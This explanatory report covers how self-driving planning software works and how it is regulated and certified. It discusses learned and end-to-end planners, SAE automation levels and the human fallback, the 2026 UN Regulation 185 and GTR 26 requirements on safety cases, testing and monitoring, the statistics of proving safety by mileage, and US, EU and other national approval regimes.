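# Rules and certification for self-driving planning software, and the role of the human fallback

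## What a driving planner does and how vehicle rules work

An automated vehicle uses software to do some or all of a human driver's work. The planner is the part of that software that chooses the next manoeuvre and the path to follow. Vehicle regulations long covered equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts, and left those choices to a licensed person. That began to change around 2020, and in June 2026 governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva voted for the first global rules on systems that drive by themselves. Over the same years, engineers have been moving from planners built from written rules to planners that learn from recorded or simulated driving. Some of the resulting systems still need a person in the car who can take over when the software cannot continue.

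Suppose such a car is travelling at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway. A road crew has just closed that lane 300 metres ahead, about eleven seconds away, but has not yet put up warning signs. The car can infer the closure only from a row of cones, a parked truck and other cars drifting left.

The software has four jobs. Perception uses cameras, radar and other sensors to identify and locate what is around the car, here the cones, the truck and a van alongside in the left lane. Prediction estimates what the moving things will do over the next few seconds, such as whether the van will slow down and leave a gap. Planning then chooses a course of action, which could be merging ahead of the van, braking and merging behind it, or stopping short of the cones. Planning can fail even when the car has recognised every cone. Control converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

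### Written rules, learned planners and end-to-end systems

Traditionally, each of these jobs has its own module, which passes its result to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that this design is attractive because every module has a clear technical goal and engineers can trace a failure to its source fairly easily.

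In a rule-based planner, engineers write driving decisions as explicit rules. One rule might be that when an object blocks the lane, the car merges if the gap in the next lane is longer than two seconds and brakes otherwise. Anyone can check that rule against the traffic code, but driving requires a great many such rules. The planner needs rules to tell whether traffic cones mark a closure or fell off a lorry, and to decide what to do if a worker waves the car through or the painted lines lead straight into the cones. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the range of possible situations is effectively unbounded, and engineers may spend years adding rules of thumb for rare cases that people handle intuitively.

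In a modular system, a learned planner replaces only the planning rules, so a trained model chooses the path. The planner still receives a list of objects and their predicted movements from the earlier modules, and it still passes a path to the controller. An engineer can inspect these inputs and outputs, but it is much harder to understand how the model chose the path.

An end-to-end system uses one trained model for everything from sensor input to driving decision. This is meant to avoid the problems of dividing the work between modules. Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may tune a perception module to score well on object detection, which is only weakly connected with driving well, and that a planner working from a simplified summary of the scene lacks information that the sensors captured. Training the whole system towards one goal lets the model learn which details matter.

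The label "end-to-end" misleads people, though, because many end-to-end systems have recognisable parts. UniAD, one of the best-known research designs, contains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, and its designers organised all of them around the final plan. A more useful test is whether a planning error during training also changes the parts that handle perception. If it does, the system is end-to-end in the sense that Guan and colleagues use, and an examiner may find no separate planner to assess.

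Most learned planners are produced by two training methods, either of which can produce a planning module or a whole end-to-end system. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) calls them the two most prominent approaches to end-to-end driving.

The first is imitation learning. Engineers collect recordings of people driving, give the model the situation at each moment, and compare its output with what the person did. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference, over a very large number of examples. In its simplest form, the method doesn't tell the model which way to turn at a junction, though the same view calls for a left turn on one trip and a right turn on another. Conditional imitation learning solves this by giving the model a command such as "turn left" along with the camera image.

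A worse problem appears once the model drives. Its small errors carry the car into positions that the recorded drivers seldom got into, and because the model has few examples of these positions, it makes larger errors. In the motorway scene, most human drivers would have merged early, so the recordings would contain very few examples of a car still in the closed lane thirty metres from the cones, where a model that delayed merging would end up. ChauffeurNet, another research system, added artificial disturbances to the training data so that it also included examples of recovery. Another approach, Learning by Cheating, first trains a teacher model with access to the true state of the scene, then trains a second model, which receives only images, to copy it.

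The second method, reinforcement learning, needs no driver to copy. The model drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a score that, for example, rises with progress and drops sharply for collisions or harsh braking. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Because the model's own mistakes affect what happens next, it practices the recoveries that recordings lack. The method requires a score that captures good driving and a simulator that resembles real traffic closely enough for what the model learns to carry over. Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less common than imitation in end-to-end driving and most useful as a supplement to it.

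Neither method produces explicit code for lane closures. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* counts this as a strength, saying that models trained on millions of hours of fleet driving respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles without being programmed to. That may be true, but it gives limited assurance about any particular construction zone, since nobody has written down the limits of that ability.

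### The driving task, its limits and what happens beyond them

Regulators needed terms that do not depend on how the software works, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a full set. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis within stated conditions. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, excluding what the Commission calls strategic functions, such as scheduling the trip and selecting the destination. The regulation lists "manoeuvre planning" as a subtask, so whatever a maker uses to do the planning falls within the regulated task.

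Within that task, the 2022 text separated operational functions, which take milliseconds, from tactical ones, which take seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) dropped the timescales in March 2026, as part of bringing the definitions closer to the UN's. Operational functions are now the small corrections that hold the lane and the distance to other vehicles, plus immediate reactions to avoid a crash. Tactical functions are perceiving the surroundings and deciding on and carrying out manoeuvres. Merging behind the van is tactical, while the steering corrections made during the merge are operational. Choosing another route to avoid the roadworks is neither an operational nor a tactical function.

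The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other circumstances for which the maker designed the system. A maker might limit a system to motorways in daylight without heavy rain, and might also exclude roadworks. But a car can respect these limits only if it detects when it has reached them. In the unmarked closure, the signs that would have marked the roadworks are still in the crew's truck.

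Fallback is what happens when the system can no longer drive, because a component has failed or the car is leaving its ODD. Either a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a mitigated risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. EU texts and many engineering documents call this a "minimal risk condition". The newer UN term is arguably more accurate, since a stopped car is not always safe. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a draft passage for the UN's guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The draft describes a full stop with the parking brake on, and its examples range from stopping in the lane to finding the nearest parking space. On a motorway, those two places expose passengers to very different dangers.

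### Who must act when something goes wrong?

SAE International, a professional body of engineers, defines the most widely used scale of driving automation in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, and at levels 3 to 5 the system performs the complete driving task. The scale works better for showing who must act when something goes wrong than for ranking how clever a car is, which is how people often read it. For that purpose, only levels 2, 3 and 4 matter much.

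At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and act at once when needed, without waiting for a request. If the car heads for the cones, the driver should already have been watching them. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), places driver assistance at this level and leaves responsibility with the driver even when the system starts a manoeuvre.

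At level 3, the system drives and the person may stop watching the road, but they must act when the system alerts them. The arrangement depends on this person, called the fallback user, being awake, in the seat, and able to understand a traffic situation they have not been following. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm summary, gives eyes-off motorway driving as the typical case.

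At level 4, the system must reach a mitigated risk condition on its own, and nobody in the vehicle has a duty to help.

A level 3 design relies on a person as the fallback, and a level 4 design does not. The two are easy to confuse because a level 3 car may also be able to stop by itself when the person does not respond. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists clearer wording on this boundary as the main change in the April 2021 edition of J3016, which remains current. The catalogue entry for the ISO equivalent, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives its status as "to be revised". Its successor is at the committee draft stage, according to the project page for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* at DIN, the German standards institute. The UN rules of 2026 use ADSF-1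 for an automated driving feature that needs a fallback user and ADSF-2 for one that does not.

### Regulations, standards and guidance

J3016 is a technical standard, which SAE calls a recommended practice. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract adopts it, and a law can mention it without adopting it. For example, Regulation No. 171 cites the SAE levels in its introduction to explain where driver assistance fits, but the part that manufacturers must comply with uses the regulation's own definition of driver assistance.

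Regulations are binding, and Regulation 2022/1426 applies directly in every EU member state without national legislation. But binding requirements are not all equally strict, as the introduction to Regulation No. 171 explains. If a system "shall" do something, UNECE expects it to succeed always, including in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, circumstances may excuse a failure. If it "shall be designed to" do something, the assessor mostly examines the design, because performance is hard to verify directly. This wording can matter as much as the requirement itself for a planner that meets many variations of the same scene.

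Guidance explains a regulation but adds no duties. The UN's guidance document for automated driving, which was still circulating as a draft when governments voted on the rules, offers explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. An approval authority may still rely on it heavily.

There are two main ways to decide whether a vehicle meets the rules. Europe uses type approval, in which the manufacturer submits a representative vehicle and a file of documents to a public authority before sale. The authority, often with help from a specialised testing organisation, examines both and grants or refuses approval for the whole type. The United States uses self-certification. Federal law requires the manufacturer to certify that each vehicle meets the applicable federal safety standards, and the country's road safety agency runs its own compliance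 tests and enforces the law (NHTSA, 2020). For a learned planner, the practical difference is that a type-approval authority sees the evidence before the first car is sold, whereas a regulator under self-certification may not ask for it until something has gone wrong.

### The two UN agreements

This split explains why the UN has two treaties on vehicle rules. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations manages both and meets three times a year. The 1958 Agreement suits type approval. Its members adopt UN Regulations by qualified majority, and a member that applies a regulation recognises approvals granted by the others, so a car approved in one country needs no second approval in the others. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that the 1998 Agreement produces Global Technical Regulations, which are adopted by consensus. This agreement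 does not provide for mutual recognition, and its regulations take effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text, and a member that concludes it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation. The EU belongs to both agreements, while the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement.

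On 24 June 2026 the forum therefore voted twice on the same set of rules. In one vote, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part and unanimously backed the rules. In the other, 13 parties to the 1998 Agreement backed them, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

Under the 1958 Agreement, the regulation was still a draft that day, although press reports described the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, it becomes law at the end of January 2027 for every party that has not opted out. In early December 2026 it was not yet binding on any party. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of "roughly one month", which does not fit the treaty's timetable.

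The main UN and EU texts, in order:

- 2020: UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems. The United Nations (2020) dates it to 24 June 2020; it entered into force on 22 January 2021.
- 2022: Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, of 5 August 2022, on the type approval of fully automated vehicles. The Commission left systems with a driver as fallback to Regulation No. 157, and amended its own text in March 2026.
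- 2024: UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, in force since 22 September 2024.
- 2026: UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement, both on automated driving systems and both put to the vote on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 covers passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some small four-wheelers, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records. The working group behind the two texts already foresees at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

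## What a manufacturer must show to get an automated driving system approved

Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 share their technical requirements. The vehicle must drive safely, and the manufacturer must also show that it manages safety properly as an organisation, explain in writing why the system is safe, support that explanation with tests, and keep monitoring the vehicles after it sells them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the written explanation and the monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This is unusual for a vehicle regulation. Brakes can be tested against a required stopping distance, but nobody has found an equivalent measurement for the decision to merge.

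### Legal status and numbering

GTR No. 26 has been in the Global Registry of the 1998 Agreement since the June vote. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour, including the United States, China and the EU, while the press counted thirteen. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in early December 2026, partway through the six-month objection period that the United Nations opened on 30 July. It would be blocked only if 13 of the 62 parties objected, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. A party can also accept the text but delay applying it.

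The guidance document that explains both texts will probably arrive after the Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), some governments wanted to finish it early, while others thought a new timetable could disrupt their national consultations. The World Forum received a version as an informal paper for its November 2026 session and may adopt the official version in March 2027. If the Regulation takes effect at the end of January, approval authorities will spend about two months applying binding rules with only draft guidance.

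The technical sections of the Regulation are numbered two higher than those of the GTR, and some of the Regulation's numbers evidently ended up in the GTR by mistake. In November 2026 the working group proposed corrections, such as replacing "8.3.3.1" with "6.3.3.1" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

| Subject | GTR No. 26: requirement | GTR No. 26: authority's check | Regulation No. 185: the same two places |
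|---|---|---|---|
| Driving performance | 4.1 | through the safety case, 6.3 | 6.1 and 8.3 |
| Safety management system | 5.1 | 6.1 | 7.1 and 8.1 |
| Test environments | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 and 8.2 |
| Safety case | 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.3 and 8.3 |
| Confirmatory tests | none | 6.3.3 | 8.3.3 |

Most published comments cite the January 2026 draft of the GTR, so some subparagraph numbers may have changed since. The June changes to the Regulation were mostly editorial, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also lists amendments to the fallback requirements and data-recording specifications.

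### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

Under the general safety requirement, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" (GTR 3.1).

The first part allows some risk to remain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, the manufacturer must show that this risk is below the level at which it becomes unreasonable. The draft gives no figure for that level.

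The second part makes the first more concrete, because most people have an idea of how a careful driver behaves. A careful driver is a higher standard than an average one. Crash statistics for ordinary traffic include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a system that matched those statistics could still drive much worse than someone competent and careful. In the motorway example, a careful driver who saw several cars drift out of the right-hand lane would probably slow down before knowing why. A system that held 100 km/h until it had identified a cone might still avoid a crash, but it would have driven worse than that person.

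### Ordinary driving, emergencies and faults

The driving requirements cover nominal, critical and failure situations. Roughly, a nominal situation is ordinary traffic within the operational design domain, a critical situation involves imminent danger of collision, and a failure situation begins with a fault in the system or the vehicle and requires fallback.

In nominal driving, the system must detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task, comply with traffic rules (GTR 4.1.2.6) and avoid causing collisions (4.1.2.1). Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, lists further duties in its comments on the draft, such as reacting properly to priority vehicles and not disrupting traffic flow unreasonably. These duties can conflict. At the unmarked lane closure, stopping short of the cones avoids hitting them but leaves a stationary car on a motorway,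 while merging promptly might mean crossing a solid line. The manufacturer has to justify how the planner chooses between such options.

The wording is less strict for critical situations. When a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity", which allows for failure if the phrase has the same meaning as in Regulation No. 171. After a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs otherwise (4.1.3.2). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade group, objects that in many places such an agent may be far away.

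The Alliance objects mainly to the sentence on causing collisions, which has no exceptions. In its comments, it cites blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping distances, and proposes a test of unreasonable risk instead. The objection is partly met because the sentence covers only collisions that the automated car causes, so it would not apply to a car hit from behind at a red light. But causes are often disputed, and the GTR acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis is complex. If an automated car brakes hard for a plastic bag and a van runs into it, lawyers could argue over which vehicle caused the collision.

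In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user" (paragraph 2.21). According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the meeting, the draft already describes animal behaviour in Annex 5 as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the wider definition would require vehicles to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later session.

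### The safety management system

A safety management system is a company's processes for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking that someone has dealt with them. Under the draft GTR, it must cover development, production, deployment and operation on the road, and both internal and external auditors must examine it periodically, as Sidley explains. The system includes risk management (5.1.3) and safety requirements for suppliers (5.1.4.2). The authority then audits the safety management system (6.1).

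Authorities regulate a manufacturer's practices because they see a vehicle for only a few weeks, while the manufacturer may keep changing its software for ten years. If the manufacturer cannot reliably detect that an update made merging worse, a good approval test result soon loses its value.

Carmakers find the management system requirement excessive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules about process depend on the judgement of the people involved and set no minimum level of performance. It adds that manufacturers already follow overlapping international standards for functional safety, cybersecurity and risk management, and would have to describe the same work again in different terms. The draft also doesn't specify the auditors' qualifications or how often audits must take place. The Alliance's first objection is correct, since a well-organised company can build an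 unsafe car, but it is weaker because manufacturers must show more than a management system.

### The safety case

The manufacturer must argue in a safety case that its system is safe enough. The main parts of the safety case are a description of the system, a safety concept, and the argument itself (5.3.1 to 5.3.3). The description must state the operational design domain in detail, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other traffic the system may meet.

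The argument consists of claims, reasons for believing them, and evidence. For the motorway system, one claim might be that the vehicle handles an unannounced lane closure without unreasonable risk. The manufacturer could argue that the system detects cones at 150 metres in daylight, that it can stop comfortably from 100 km/h within that distance, and that it slows whenever it cannot find a gap. Each of these statements needs its own evidence, such as detection results, braking measurements and simulated merges with different gaps. An assessor can challenge any step in the argument, for example by asking how far away the system can detect a cone in low sun, or one that has fallen over. UL 4600, an American engineering standard, uses the same general method.

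The draft requires the manufacturer to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance complains that no one has defined how many scenarios are enough, which leaves companies with what it calls an infinite test space. That worry is fair, but manufacturers would tune their systems to a fixed list of scenarios, and a learned planner is particularly easy to tune in this way.

Someone independent must also review the case (5.3.4). The January draft left open whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the development team, and it asks who is liable if a safety problem emerges after a reviewer approves a case.

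Consumer Reports supports the safety case but warns that under self-certification, without an independent assessment, the manufacturer alone would decide whether a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. Carmakers object to review before deployment and want the US regulator to concentrate on audits and on enforcement once vehicles are in use. Their approach would expose other road users to the risk of a flawed safety case, since its errors may not be found until the vehicles are on the road.

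### Testing and the authority's own checks

The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. In simulation, a manufacturer can run a lane closure thousands of times with different gaps, speeds and weather. Track tests use a real vehicle and can safely include a near-collision, but a manufacturer can run only a modest number of them. Driving on public roads exposes the system to situations that nobody thought of, but the manufacturer cannot choose when they occur.

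The draft requires the manufacturer to show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits (5.2.1). An unrealistic simulator can hide a planner's faults, for example if simulated drivers always make room for a merging car. The Alliance accepts the principle but calls the details extremely prescriptive, because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff who work on the tools.

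The number of tests needed is still disputed, even for the fallback response. In April 2026 the European Commission suggested guidance on the word "sufficient" in paragraph 7.3.2.14 of the Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the revised wording encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, and that it drops earlier references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A manufacturer may still use statistics, but the guidance would give less support to an assessor who considers a test with a dozen people too small.

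The authority examines the test environments (6.2) and the safety case (6.3). The draft then lets each country choose whether to run confirmatory tests (6.3.3), partly on public roads (6.3.3.4). These spot checks can reveal that a vehicle behaves differently from the manufacturer's description, but a few dozen runs cannot establish that it is safe in general. The Alliance would prefer authorities to audit the manufacturer's own tests, and worries about duplication and about liability if something goes wrong on the road.

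The Alliance asserts that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft Regulation envisages. It has an interest in saying so, but governments have touched on the same problem. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that merely receive approvals from elsewhere. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. This follows from mutual recognition, and it means every country applying the Regulation depends on the quality of the least demanding authority among them.

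### Monitoring after sale

After approval, the manufacturer must still monitor the vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Under the draft, it must notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences. It must also report both these and a broader class of significant occurrences within a short time, and describe wider trends in periodic reports.

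The thresholds for reporting a crash are disputed. A crash is reportable if it causes an injury that needs medical attention or if a vehicle has to be towed away. The Alliance points out that the first criterion could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. The second could cover a slow bump that breaks a sensor and leaves the car unable to drive. Higher thresholds would prevent many trivial reports, but they would also hide the pattern of small errors that often precedes a serious crash.

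Draft guidance would extend reporting to poor driving that doesn't cause a crash. In one proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, reportable failures include systematic or repeated deviations from the driving requirements. This would presumably cover a fleet that kept merging too late at lane closures, even if nobody had been hurt. Another proposal treats a limitation as an unreasonable risk when it affects the system's ability to drive within its declared domain and goes beyond expected variability. Manufacturers would therefore need to measure ordinary driving carefully to know how much variation to expect.

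Vehicles must also carry a data storage system that records safety-related information and protects it from tampering. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data electronically in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply what they need to interpret it.

Consumer Reports also wants regulators to collect the number of miles driven with the system active, because a crash count means little without it. Ten crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but could be impressive over 100 million.

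### Why mileage alone cannot prove the benchmark

It takes far too long to compare a system with a human driver by counting deaths on the road, the most natural measure, because deaths are so rare per mile.

Suppose a system has a true rate of *p* deaths per mile and every mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If a tester sees no deaths in *n* miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing none. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

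To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is below 1 death per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the recent average on American roads, a manufacturer must drive it about 300 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 500 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need twelve years. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

A manufacturer could also fail this test with a system that would save many lives. A system exactly as safe as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. A system twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and it would have to be about thirteen times as safe to have an 80% chance.

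All of these figures assume that the system stays the same. The manufacturer will change the software many times in twelve years, and each time it would have to argue that the miles driven on earlier versions still count. The miles must also resemble the intended use, since driving on an empty motorway in good weather provides little evidence of how the system handles roadworks in rain. If a competent and careful driver has half the average death rate, the target doubles to 600 million miles.

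Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. If careful drivers had a minor collision every 500,000 miles, a system could demonstrate a lower rate with 1.5 million collision-free miles. But a system that rarely has minor collisions may still perform badly in the rare situations that kill people.

A European Commission paper of October 2026 takes this idea further with "safety performance indicators", some of which measure risky driving before any crash. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test on SHRP2, a large American collection of recorded human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers checked how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832. These results are useful for monitoring because a fleet produces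 such data every day, but they do not convert into a death rate. The recordings also come from human drivers, and an automated system may become unsafe in ways that following distance does not capture.

### Three ways to apply the benchmark

Consumer Reports and the carmakers approach the issue from opposite sides, but they agree that the comparison with a human driver is too vague. Consumer Reports considers a hypothetical driver a sound general concept but insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and regulators can check. It wants to add enforceable standards and independent verification. In its December 2024 survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones. These results show what the public expects but don't help in choosing a criterion.

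The Alliance argues that setting a benchmark no one can yet quantify will cause delay and confusion. For now, it would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk while researchers develop measures for particular scenarios. But "unreasonable risk" has not been quantified either, so the main effect of the change would be to remove the comparison that an outsider could use to challenge the manufacturer.

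Carmakers have a better argument for performance-based rules in general, which state the required result and leave the method to the manufacturer. These rules do not favour one sensor or software design over another, and they do not become obsolete when engineers find a better one. A regulation that required a separate, inspectable planning module would have excluded end-to-end systems without evidence that they were less safe. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in its comments on the draft (AAMVA, 2026). But performance-based rules make measurement more important, because they work only if someone can tell whether the vehicle achieved the result.

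The draft guidance lets manufacturers choose their method. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it describes the careful driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers must explain how they apply this concept and account for national differences. They may combine several approaches, none of which is presumed better than the others.

One approach, also named in a British proposal of May 2026, uses a reference driver, a model of how a careful person would respond in a given scenario. For example, a reference driver travelling at 100 km/h might take one second to react and then brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car would travel 28 metres before braking and 64 metres during it, 92 metres in all. If an obstacle becomes visible at 120 metres, the reference driver stops in time, and so must the automated system. If it becomes visible at 80 metres, the reference driver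 hits it, and the system may be excused for doing the same. With a reaction time of half a second, however, the reference driver stops in 78 metres, so the system must also stop in time. Whether the system passes can therefore depend on the assumed reaction time, and reasonable people will disagree about what that should be.

A behaviour-based approach replaces the braking model with a description of what careful drivers do, such as slowing when the traffic ahead leaves a lane for no visible reason. Assessors can check for such behaviour in many scenarios. The approach gives credit for caution before an emergency, which the braking model does not cover, but any list of good behaviours will be incomplete.

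Manufacturers can also use data on real drivers, which the guidance says should be appropriately selected, processed and interpreted. Selection is probably the hardest part. Removing drunk drivers from the data is uncontroversial, but it is less clear whether to remove everyone who was speeding slightly, and that decision changes the target the system must meet.

A comparison of total risk, however accurate, is not enough to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen argue, in a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, that the vehicle must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving negligently. If a fleet cut total deaths from 100 to 60 a year but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, it would be safer than human drivers overall, but pedestrians would have good reason to object. Koopman and Widen also would not accept a fleet's good average safety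 record as an excuse for one of its cars running a red light.

Because there is no preferred method, two manufacturers could meet the same benchmark with quite different levels of safety, and two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. The UN working party has set up workshops where authorities and industry can compare interpretations, and the first took place on 15 October 2026. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the regulations as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. It seems right to read an approval under them the same way, at least until authorities have decided a few cases.

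### The EU's own regulation

The EU already had rules for vehicles that need no driver, in the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, amended in March 2026 by Regulation 2026/481. These rules are narrower in scope than Regulation No. 185. The 2022 text left out features that need a fallback user and limited the permitted uses to three: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, travelling between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. A private car that could drive itself on any motorway would not qualify. According to Inside Global Tech, Regulation No. 185 applies to any feature that can perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain, whether or not it needs a fallback user.

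EU law also limited approval of fully automated vehicles at first to small series, which for passenger cars meant 1,500 of each type per year. The cap limited the harm that a mistaken approval could do, but it made large robotaxi fleets impractical and slowed the collection of the mileage that would show how safe the vehicles were. In 2025 the Commission announced plans to lift the cap, starting with automated parking.

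Parking is a sensible place to start, because speeds are low and stopping is nearly always safe. In automated valet parking, the driver gets out and the car finds a space by itself within a designated car park. The 2022 text allows the car to rely on markers and sensors installed in the building. The car park operator may then provide part of the perception, so the manufacturer's evidence has to cover equipment it does not build or maintain. The UN working party was still discussing automated parking systems in September 2026.

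## How the United States, Britain and China decide whether a system may be used

All three governments backed the UN rules in June 2026, so they broadly agree on what a safe automated driving system should do. They differ over who checks the system and when. Federal officials in the United States seldom examine a planner before the car is on the road. Britain has passed a law for a minister to decide beforehand whether a system may be used. From July 2027, China will add tests by independent laboratories to its review of the manufacturer's documents.

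### Federal standards that leave out driving decisions

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as stopping distances, windscreen wipers and tyre labels. None of these standards tests a car's choice of manoeuvre. A company can add an automated driving system to a conventional car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals, and certify it without showing anyone how the planning software handles situations such as a row of traffic cones.

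Cars without those controls are harder to certify, because many of the standards assume a driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot pedal. In June 2026 the road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles without manual controls. The law firm briefing *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that the permitted stopping distances would stay the same, but the measurement would begin when the system sends its electronic braking command. A car that detected the lane closure far too late could still pass, since the test starts after the decision to brake.

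Until such changes take effect, a manufacturer that wants to leave out the pedals needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice of 31 July, describes two kinds. Special Exemptions are for research, demonstrations and similar purposes. The agency issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025. General Exemptions allow a company to sell vehicles or use them in a commercial service. The company must show, for instance, that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption serves the public interest.

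In the past, NHTSA rarely attached conditions to General Exemptions, and those it did attach lasted for the life of the vehicle. Lifetime conditions work less well for a self-driving vehicle than for one with fixed equipment, because its software may cover a few streets one year and a whole city the next. Under the new approach, the exemption's one permanent condition is that the vehicles remain under federal oversight. A separate "operational authorization" sets out what the vehicles may currently do. NHTSA can widen it as the system improves, or change its terms if a safety problem appears. The interim guidance, which the July notice opened for comment, describes the information NHTSA finds most useful in applications and has a section on automated driving.

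Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi business, was the first company to benefit. Its vehicles have no steering wheel, and on 30 July NHTSA allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 of them a year for two years, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026).

NHTSA can set detailed operating conditions for a Zoox because the vehicle has no steering wheel and so needs an exemption. It has no such power over a robotaxi built on an ordinary car, even though the two planners may face the same traffic. As the agency removes the pedal and wiper requirements, fewer manufacturers will need an exemption. Unless a standard for how the system drives is in place first, these changes could leave NHTSA with less control before deployment than it has now.

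### Plans for a federal driving standard

NHTSA had proposed another route in January 2025. Under a voluntary programme called AV STEP, companies would have reported on their operations and submitted to independent assessment, and could have received exemptions in return. The agency withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the vote in Geneva, mainly because hardly any companies would have joined. Crowell & Moring quote the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's warning that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council, a safety non-profit, had responded to the same weakness by calling for the programme to be compulsory.

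On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it had started a rulemaking on performance requirements for automated driving systems (RIN 2127-AM99 in the federal agenda). It expects the rulemaking to produce one or more binding federal safety standards. By law, such a standard must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", and its test procedures must be objective.

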